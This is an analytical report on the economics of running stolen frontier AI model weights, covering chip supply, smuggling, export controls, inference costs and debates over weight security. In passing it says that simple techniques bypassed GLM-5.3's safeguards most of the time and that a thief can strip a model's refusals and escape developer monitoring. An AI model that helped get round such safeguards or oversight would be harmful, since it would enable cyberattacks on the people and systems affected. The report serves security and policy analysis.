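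Electricity adds little to the cost, though it limits where a thief can put the machine. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 10-kilowatt node uses $24 of electricity per day, about 1 percent of the daily rent for eight B300s. The server with two gaming cards draws about as much as an electric kettle and could run in a home. A full node needs special wiring and strong cooling, and a 72-chip rack needs a data centre with liquid cooling.

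### Who holds the chips

By late 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, around half of them from Nvidia. Running K3 takes 8 to 32 chips, so the world's stock is hundreds of thousands of times larger than a thief needs.

Most of this computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China, including Chinese-made chips.

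A few companies own the largest machines. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have each had one of the world's largest AI data centres, and the record for computing power has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies often use machines that another company owns, as Anthropic does with Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business. Most other organisations can't afford the leading machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that Colossus had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025 and used about 300 megawatts.

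Single nodes are much more widespread. GPUTable tracks more than 35 cloud providers, and two that aren't giants, Umans and Hyperstack, both had enough chips for K3 within a day of its release. Some universities and governments have far more than a few nodes. Isambard-AI, a UK government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The typical academic research group has something closer to a single server, like the Tsinghua team that ran DeepSeek-R1 on two gaming cards.

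These stocks are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those TPUs have the computing power of 2 million H100s, which is about the total that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025.

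In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing power. The agent figure uses a new index that also includes memory and the links between chips, which limit K3 most when it generates text. Most of the gain comes from newer chips, so a thief who already owns older ones doesn't benefit from it.

### Chips in China

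China matters here because the most capable attackers, in RAND's OC5 category, are states, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). An H100-equivalent is hardware that matches one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. That many actual H100s could run about 20,000 copies of K3.

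The estimate is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Known allegations, most of which courts have yet to rule on, total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, concluded that the cases it could document almost certainly understate the true volume. Separate evidence comes from trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

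SemiAnalysis data show that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1,000 watts per chip, that would be up to 1.5 million chips, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 through 2025. The two figures may cover different periods, and SemiAnalysis may have included power for cooling. By either estimate, a Chinese state agency would have no trouble finding a few nodes. Smaller buyers pay more, since resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

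Measuring chips by their arithmetic speed also understates what China can run. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, before the US restricted the chip in April 2025. Epoch AI counts them as 220,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, so there must be nearly 1.5 million of them. Each has 96 GB of memory and slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100. Decode is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, so H20s are much more useful for it than you would expect from their arithmetic speed.

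Nvidia has also tried to resume legal sales. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was restarting production of H200s for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

China's own chips are a smaller source. Huawei's Ascend series made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Such limited capacity seriously hinders training frontier models, but not running one. In 2025, Huawei engineers described serving the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on a system of 384 linked Ascend chips. That system has about 49 TB of fast memory, over 30 times the size of K3's files. A thief would still have to adapt the software to run a stolen US model on Ascend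 chips.

### The November 2026 export rule

Until recently, US rules restricted shipments of chips to China but generally allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, introduced a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

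The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers.

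"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For a B300 at 4 bits, that is

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

so the threshold corresponds to about 200 B300s, or about 760 H100s. It applies whether the customer trains models or runs them, apart from an exception for commercial recommendation systems. The threshold measures arithmetic, not memory, and is about 25 times what one copy of K3 needs. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that want to train or serve models on a large scale, and it would do less to limit an organisation that needs a single node.

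The rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of a wider set of controls. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that wider set. The remaining controls described here apply to the chips and related technology.

Cloud providers now have more reason to check who their customers are, because what a supplier knows about them can determine whether it needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to review these checks promptly. Under the rule, a customer's headquarters, ultimate parent company and total use matter, but they don't show which model the customer is running, so a provider could follow the rule carefully and still not notice a stolen model.

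The early effects appear to be large. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia asked manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

### What falling prices mean for a stolen model

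Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold per year. Much of that decline comes from newer models, but a stolen model gets cheaper to run only if hardware gets cheaper or serving software improves.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, come closest to separating these causes. They combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then fitted

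log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the model's score and t is time. β₂ shows how quickly the price of a given score changes. For the best-value models of each period, prices fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition maths problems.

Some of that decline could just mean that companies accepted lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any provider can serve, so that competition should keep prices close to costs. The declines were 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold. They then took out the effect of hardware, whose cost for the same performance falls by 30 percent per year, or 1.43-fold:

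4.6 / 1.43 = 3.2

The remaining factor of about 3 combines better models with better serving software, and the study doesn't separate the two. For a fixed model, the yearly improvement should therefore be between 1.43-fold, if that whole factor came from better models, and 4.6-fold, if it all came from software. The table applies each rate to a job that costs $1,000 today.

| What improves | Yearly factor | Cost after two years |
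|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.43 | $490 |
| Hardware, plus the whole remaining factor | 4.6 | $47 |
| Everything, at Epoch AI's 2026 rate | 13 | $6 |

The 4.6-fold decline in the middle row is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 2.2 to 9.6. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best-value ones, they found that GPQA prices fell just 1.2-fold per year.

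Serving software can improve quickly after a model's release. K3's fastest single-user speed, for example, more than doubled in about three months. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a general pattern in which new chips bring a jump in performance each year and software improves it continuously in between. But the gains for any one model should slow as engineers remove the worst inefficiencies, and a thief benefits only if the public software works with the stolen model's design.

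The hardware part of the decline may not help a thief who rents. Hyperstack's H100s cost $2 per hour when it ran K3 in July, and the average market price was almost $3 by late November. H200 prices rose 14.7 percent in one week. Nvidia said on its November 17 earnings call that customers were renewing long leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, is already shipping in large numbers and brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. But rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the coming year, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

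The long-term trend is also for the price of arithmetic, but memory determines how small a usable machine can be. The fast memory in an AI chip is its most expensive component, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. A thief who is waiting to run K3 affordably on a small machine therefore needs memory prices to fall, but they have been rising in 2026.

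## What could thieves with different amounts of hardware get done?

How much work a stolen model finishes on a given machine depends on the machine's speed, how many tokens each job takes, and how many of those tokens the model has to write. Writing tokens is much slower than rereading cached text.

### How much does an agent write?

If a job has a budget of 10 million tokens and the model writes 5 percent of them, writing those 500,000 tokens takes about 35 hours at 4 tokens per second, 7 hours at 20 and 1.4 hours at 100. A home user got 4 tokens per second from a compressed K3, according to 0dev. Eight GB300s reach roughly 100 without speculative decoding.

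Coding agents write far less than 5 percent of the tokens they process. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for their own work. The agents read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 186.9 million, or 0.34 percent of the total. At that share, the model writes 34,000 tokens in a 10-million-token job. Writing them takes 2.4 hours at 4 tokens per second, 28 minutes at 20 and under six minutes at 100.

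Other logs give similar figures. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared a period when one company used Claude Opus with a later period when it ran a GLM model on its own machines. The last row comes from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, which describes the recorded sessions used in its K3 tests.

| Logs | Tokens read | Tokens written | Share written | Input taken from the cache |
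|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 developers, Claude Code and Codex | 54.9 billion | 186.9 million | 0.34% | 95.7% |
| One company, Claude Opus | 15.31 billion | 20.2 million | 0.13% | 99.3% |
| The same company, GLM on its own machines | 900 million | 5.06 million | 0.56% | 86.4% |
| Median turn in SemiAnalysis' sessions | 142,000 | 444 | 0.31% | 92.6% in one example |

The company's developers produced about the same amount of code in both periods, although Claude wrote four times as many tokens. Different models can therefore need very different numbers of tokens for the same work.

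A model probably writes a larger share of its token budget on jobs that need more thinking. If it read 65,000 tokens per call and wrote all 16,000 reasoning tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, writing would account for about 20 percent of the budget.

The model also has to process any input that isn't in the cache. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, this was 4.3 percent of the input, or about 425,000 tokens in a 10-million-token job. About a fifth of it was new, and the rest was old text that had dropped out of the provider's cache, usually while the user was reading or typing. A thief running one session can keep K3's small cache for as long as necessary, so the model would have to process only about 88,000 tokens of input.

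### K3 on three machines

The comparison uses one machine from each hardware level, with these assumptions:

- **Single server.** Unsloth's guide to running Moonshot AI's K3 asks for 1.6 TB of combined memory for a lossless version and 726 GB for the smallest 2-bit one. The range runs from the home user's 2-bit version, which wrote 4 tokens per second and read about 60, to a calculated 15 for the original weights. Wang and colleagues read 1,200 to 1,800 tokens per second with DeepSeek. K3 uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token, so the upper estimate assumes 500. The machine costs an assumed $60,000, lasts three years and draws 2 kilowatts.
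- **Few nodes.** One node of eight B300s rents for $87 per hour. With a single coding session, it wrote 220 tokens per second and took 1.69 seconds to produce its first token, according to Morph's *InferenceX, explained*. At about 7,100 new input tokens per turn, that delay implies a reading speed of roughly 4,000 tokens per second.
- **Cluster.** A rack of 72 GB300s rents for $310 to $780 per hour.

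The daily totals count everything the model reads or writes, including cached text. The single server's totals follow from the speeds above and the mix of reading and writing in Zhu and colleagues' logs. The node's totals come from SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, and the rack's come from SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* and *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*.

| | Single server | 8 B300s | 72 GB300s |
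|---|---|---|---|
| Version of K3 | 2-bit or original | Original | Original, up to nine copies |
| Tokens written per second, one session | 4–15 | 110–220 | 110–840 |
| Long coding sessions at once | 1–2 | 1–8 | about 170 |
| Total tokens per day | 56–278 million | 1.4–4.2 billion | 50–74 billion |
| Cost per million total tokens | $0.21–1.07 | $0.50–1.49 | $0.10–0.37 |
| 10-million-token coding jobs per day | 6–28 | 140–420 | 5,000–7,400 |

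The single server looks cheap per token because the calculation assumes its owner keeps it busy day and night for three years. If it ran for only a tenth of that time, each token would cost almost ten times as much.

Performance at the "few nodes" level varies much more than the example of one B300 node suggests. Four B300 nodes could process about 17 billion tokens per day, while Hyperstack's 32 H100s served a single user barely faster than the home machine did.

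H200s generate text quickly for each user, but their total throughput is very low. In SemiAnalysis' chip comparison, K3 generated 107 tokens per second for each user on H200s, yet each chip processed only 70 total tokens per second. At that rate, 16 chips would process 97 million tokens per day, less than the upper estimate for a single server. A typical turn would take about two minutes, although generating 444 tokens takes only four seconds. The system probably spent most of the rest of the time reprocessing text that it couldn't keep in memory.

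Nvidia reports a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a smaller model, with 57.5 agents per chip on a GB300 rack and 1.4 on H200s. Both figures come from a test described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). Nvidia tuned the GB300 setup itself. Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup and warned that it might have more room for improvement, so better software could help a thief with older chips.

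### How long one job takes

For one session, the model's working time is

time = tokens written / writing speed + uncached tokens read / reading speed

The table applies this to jobs of 10 million and 100 million tokens, each with the same 4.3 percent of input to process.

| Budget | Share written | Slow single server | Fast single server | 8 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.34% (coding) | 4.3 hours | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
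| 10 million | 5% | 37 hours | 9.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 10 million | 20% (heavy reasoning) | 6 days | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 100 million | 0.34% (coding) | 43 hours | 9 hours | 43 minutes |
| 100 million | 5% | 15 days | 4 days | 6.6 hours |
| 100 million | 20% (heavy reasoning) | 59 days | 16 days | 26 hours |

The four-minute figure is optimistic. When SemiAnalysis replayed recorded coding sessions at 200 tokens per second, which is within the speed range of a single session, a B300 node processed about 16,000 total tokens per second. At that rate, 10 million tokens take about ten minutes. The replay preserves the timing of the original sessions, which may account for much of the difference.

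Agents also spend time running tools. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that agents doing general research spent up to 28.7 percent of their time on tools, mainly searching and reading the web. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, 4 percent of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but those calls made up 85 percent of tool time. An agent on a fast node might spend longer waiting for a program's tests to finish than writing the code, but the model is more likely to be the bottleneck on a slow server.

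A cluster helps little with a single job. K3 reached its fastest reported speed, 842 tokens per second, on only 16 GB300s. The rest of a 72-chip rack is useful only if the thief has other jobs to run.

### How many workers is that?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates in two ways how many tokens correspond to a person's working day. If people think at about 380 words per minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens. Alternatively, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that took a person an hour, so a day's work would need 0.8 to 8 million.

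Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models processed about 19 trillion tokens per day in 2025. Combining two methods gave an estimate of about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks the models could already handle. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of the human brain's computing power gave only about 100,000 workers.

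The next table applies Epoch AI's conversions to the tokens that K3 would write on coding jobs.

| Machine | Tokens written per day | Workers, by thinking speed | Workers, by software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single server | 0.2–0.9 million | 0.8–4 | 0.02–1.2 |
| 8 B300s | 5–14 million | 20–60 | 0.6–18 |
| 72 GB300s | 170–250 million | 700–1,000 | 20–310 |

AISI's results suggest higher numbers. With 50 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded four times out of five at jobs that would take a person about 14 hours. A single server could attempt one to six such jobs per day, roughly the work of two to eight people. A B300 node could match roughly 40 to 120 people. AISI used hacking tasks and newer models than GPT-5, which may explain much of the difference. K3 may not be as good at hacking as those models.

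For a group like RAND's OC3 attackers, with about ten experienced professionals, a B300 node could add anywhere from the work of a part-time assistant to several times the work of the existing team. A single server could add the work of a few people at most, and only on tasks the model does well. People would still have to choose the tasks and check the results.

Forecasts of very large AI workforces assume far more hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model by the end of 2027, each producing 500 words per second, or 50 times human thinking speed. K3's fastest sessions already exceed 600 words per second, but each uses 16 GB300s, so a million sessions would need 16 million. The forecast assumes specialised chips and more efficient models.

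### A thief compared with the developer

OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In its estimate of digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power went to running models. That share would equal about 300,000 B300s in 8-bit arithmetic. If they all served K3 as efficiently as a GB300 rack does, they would process about 210 trillion total tokens per day.

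One rack would produce about 1/4,000 of that output, a busy B300 node about 1/50,000, and the faster single server about 1/750,000. The gaps are probably wider by now, because OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the two preceding years.

The gap in speed is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues found median speeds of about 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex in their logs. A thief with a B300 node could run one session several times faster than that, while the faster single server would run at a third to half of those speeds. A developer's main advantage is that it can serve millions of people at once.

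### What limits each use

**A few hard problems.** The limit is how quickly the model can generate text in one session. A single server may be enough if the thief can wait days or weeks, and a B300 node finishes most such jobs in hours. This approach would suit mathematical research or a search for flaws in a program the thief has already downloaded, because nothing outside the machine depends on a quick answer.

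**Reading an archive.** Sorting a million stolen documents of 5,000 tokens each means processing 5 billion uncached tokens, and arithmetic is the bottleneck. A single server processing 500 tokens per second would need almost four months, and the slower server would need more than two and a half years. In the SGLang team's highest-throughput test, eight GB300s processed about 20,000 tokens per second, which would finish the job in three days.

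A thief running **thousands of parallel sessions** would run short of accelerator memory, because every session needs its own cache. At about 170 long sessions per rack, a thousand K3 sessions would need six racks. Nvidia's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro works out to over 4,000 agents per rack, but the requests in that test averaged only about 27,000 tokens of input. Splitting a large job into short, independent pieces could therefore reduce the hardware needed considerably.

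**Real-time interaction.** Customers notice both the delay before an answer and the speed at which it appears. Artificial Analysis' lowest tier for agent services requires about 20 tokens per second and a first token that almost always arrives within ten seconds. The faster single server writes 15 tokens per second and would take about 14 seconds to read 7,100 new tokens before starting its answer. The slower one would take two minutes. A B300 node with one user would meet even the highest tier, which requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within three seconds. A thief who wanted K3 to hold live conversations with victims, or respond to a network's defenders as they acted, would probably need at least a node.

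**A public service** would be limited by the total output of its hardware. Epoch AI assumed that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages per day in late 2025, at 4,000 tokens each. At the highest throughput the SGLang team measured, eight GB300s could generate about 54,000 messages of that length per day, and a full rack about 485,000. That would be enough for a criminal group with a few thousand paying customers, though each would get only about 19 tokens per second. Matching ChatGPT's 2025 volume would take more than 8,000 racks.

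### A model three to four times larger

A model with 10 trillion parameters, 3.6 times K3's size, would take up 5.6 TB at K3's average of 4.5 bits per weight. The speeds below assume that it also has 3.6 times as many active parameters as K3.

On a single server with enough memory, writing speed would fall to between 1 and 4 tokens per second. A 10-million-token coding job would take 3 to 15 hours, or about 1.5 to 5.5 days if the model wrote 5 percent of the tokens. The memory alone would cost roughly $80,000 to $180,000 at the prices forum users quoted. Fitting the model into 1.5 TB of memory instead would leave 1.2 bits per parameter, fewer than in the smallest version of K3 that keeps all its experts.

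The few-nodes level would change most. K3 fits on one B300 node, but this model would need three, or four if its dimensions didn't divide evenly among 24 chips. Renting them would cost $260 to $350 per hour. A poor network between the nodes could also slow the model by much more than 3.6 times.

A 72-chip rack has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for three copies of the larger model with some room for the cache. The rack's total output would fall to perhaps 14 to 20 billion tokens per day, but each copy could still run entirely on fast links. The larger model would therefore widen the gap between a thief with a few nodes and one with a cluster.

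### Which numbers matter most

The table varies one input at a time. The task times are for a 10-million-token job on the faster single server. Unless otherwise stated, the share of tokens the model writes is that of a coding agent.

| Uncertain input | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens written | 0.13–20% | 29 minutes to 37 hours |
| Tokens per human workday | 0.24–8 million | 33-fold change in the number of workers |
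| Cache | Always kept, or never used | 41 minutes to 6.2 hours |
| Server speed | Slow or fast version | 4.3 hours to 52 minutes |
| Rental price of a GB300 rack | $310–780 per hour | 2.5-fold change in cost |

The written share matters most, but the logs used to estimate it cover only coding. A thief can measure it in a few trial runs. The number of workers is harder to estimate, because people and models need different amounts of time and text for the same task. The conclusion that a single server can't run a large public service is much more certain, because the server falls short by a factor of thousands or more.

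All these estimates also assume that the agent makes progress. Yuan and colleagues ran Gemma4-31B, a small open-weight model, on data-analysis tasks with and without written reasoning. It averaged 18 turns per task with reasoning and 109 without, and the longest run without reasoning took 786 turns. Most of the extra turns came from repeated attempts to edit files, 95 percent of which failed. A thief who used K3's low-effort setting to save tokens could end up using more.

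## Does the cost of running a model make its weights less worth stealing?

Renting eight B300s to run a model like K3 costs about $62,000 per month, and a thief who needs more output needs more machines. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that securing the weights matters less the more a model's ability depends on such spending. He wrote soon after OpenAI introduced o1, when unnamed employees of leading companies were telling reporters that larger training runs had brought only modest gains.

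### Ord's argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Developers increasingly improve results by spending more compute each time someone uses a model, instead of training larger models.
2. Whoever runs the model pays for that compute, and this includes a thief.
3. Stealing the weights therefore saves only the cost of training, which is a shrinking share of the total.

Ord supposes that training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while inference compute grows 100-fold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold per year as hardware and methods improve. A thief who used the model at a scale comparable to the developer's would spend far more on running it than the developer spent on training it.

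To compare the two kinds of spending, Ord gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 100 times as much inference is two orders of magnitude. Multiplying by 0.7 gives the equivalent of 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about 25 times as much. The 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord takes from earlier research. He warns against relying on the formula too heavily, because extra inference helps some tasks much more than others and many techniques stop helping beyond some point.

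Ord also describes developers spending the extra inference during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. The program's network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and together they played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search, and repeated the cycle for 40 days. The final version had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

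Ord doesn't apply this case to theft, but it implies the opposite of his main argument. The developer pays for the extra inference once, its benefits end up in the weights, and a thief gets them for free. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. AISI found that the newest models wrote 75 percent fewer tokens per solved hacking exercise than the oldest, which suggests that some of the benefits of extra inference are ending up in the weights. The newer models also gained more from very large token budgets, so both of Ord's cases seem to describe part of what developers have done since.

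### Has training stopped growing?

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold per year and training costs had grown 3.5-fold per year.

The estimates for single models are less uniform. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a 24-fold increase in a little over two years. It estimates only 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about three times GPT-4's figure. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative, but if they are roughly right, Ord's expectation of a slowdown fits OpenAI through 2025 much better than it fits xAI.

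Training also remains a large part of what developers spend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for training and research in 2025, compared with $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The training and research figure covers all of the company's experiments, so it overstates what one set of weights cost. A thief could rent eight B300s for about $760,000 per year, or about 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

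Ord is right that old weights lose value quickly. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of many benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 126, though Epoch AI estimates that it took about four times as much compute to train.

He is also right that inference compute matters a great deal. By his rule, a thief who can generate only a tenth of the tokens loses the equivalent of 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, a factor of five, which is a full year's growth. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder, found a similar effect on hacking tasks. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. The study also found that task length doubles every 5.7 months as newer models come out, and at that rate the same gain would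 take about ten months.

### How much use does serious damage take?

Running costs outweigh training costs only if someone uses the model enormously. Ord's appendix gives the total compute as

C ≈ N × D + C_post-training + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of requests and I the number of tokens per answer. For a GPT-4-level model, he assumes 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Running the model then overtakes pre-training after 10 billion answers.

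A busy B300 node would need about 140 years to reach that total, counting output tokens and uncached input tokens. A full GB300 rack would need about eight years. Ord notes that someone with a single question could use trillions of tokens on it before noticeably raising the total.

Some serious attacks take much less compute. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. Each attack took about $1,000 of compute, roughly what it costs to rent eight B300s for half a day.

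Attacking a whole network can be cheap too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. On a rented B300 node, ten such attempts would cost roughly $600 to $5,700 if K3 wrote between 0.34 and 5 percent of the tokens. The simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

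Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, argued for protecting model weights in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said the weights are the product of several expensive things: computing power, huge amounts of data and the developer's improvements to training. He called the cost of running the model, under half a cent per thousand tokens, "negligible" by comparison. The interview took place in August 2024, a month before o1 came out, and reasoning models have since multiplied the tokens used per task. But even 100 million tokens would cost only $500 at half a cent per thousand. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

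Nevo was most worried about someone using a model "to do something terrible". A better model released by the developer a few months later would make little difference to that use. A thief can also remove the model's trained refusals and avoid the developer's monitoring.

Ord's argument is stronger for uses that need constant, large-scale output, such as monitoring an entire population's messages or automating much of an economy. A thief with a few nodes could do neither, however capable the model was.

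### Does a state with its own data centres face this barrier?

A state with data centres faces almost no barrier to running a stolen model for a small number of important jobs. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so most of the hardware is probably outside frontier developers' control.

Large-scale use is harder. China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was only slightly larger than what OpenAI alone was using, so a Chinese government that wanted to offer a stolen model to everyone would have to take chips away from other work. But much of that work already consists of running Chinese models. Replacing one with a stolen model of similar size would add little to the running costs, so the cost of inference would be a poor reason not to steal it.

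Nevo said that stolen weights might advance an attacker by years. That estimate now looks too high for China. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. A country without strong developers of its own might be years behind in training models, but it can download the Chinese ones.

### Could a thief make money by selling access?

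Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a public service based on a stolen model would lose money, because a country such as Russia has too few GPUs and couldn't match the developer's economies of scale. If the stolen model were unreleased, the developer could release it and undercut the thief, though Banerjee concedes that corporate bureaucracy might slow the release.

K3's running costs mostly support him. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 include a gross margin of 40 percent, so about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue was spent on running models. A thief has no training costs to recover, so they could match the developer's price without losing money if their cost per token was at most 1.67 times the developer's. In one of SemiAnalysis' comparisons, a single B300 node cost three to five times as much per token as a GB300 rack at the same speed, which would be well over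 this limit. A thief with several racks might break even, at least until the developer cut its prices.

A public service would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service.

Criminals might pay extra for a model without safeguards, but they have free alternatives. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. The joint UK and US assessment of K3 similarly found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

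A thief who sells the weights avoids the cost of running the model. Banerjee thinks a state in the AI race might pay over $100 million for them, but doubts they would be worth that much while open-weight models are only a few months behind.

### Will small budgets catch up anyway?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that the performance of models trained or run on small budgets will approach that of the best models. The paper doesn't discuss theft, but if its prediction is right, stolen weights would soon give their holder little that others don't have.

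Their starting point is the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as training compute C increases:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above 1.7, so each step improves the model less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold per year with someone who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better training methods. With these numbers, the gap in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap starts to shrink after about ten years.

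The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from past price declines that a fixed budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Much of that improvement comes from new models, so someone running old stolen weights benefits from only part of it.

The argument is weakest where it infers useful ability from loss. Gundlach and colleagues accept that small differences in loss may matter a lot in competition, and that reinforcement learning, where models learn from trial and error, may not fit the pattern. They also found that large developers keep their lead for longer on tasks with several steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step job 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time.

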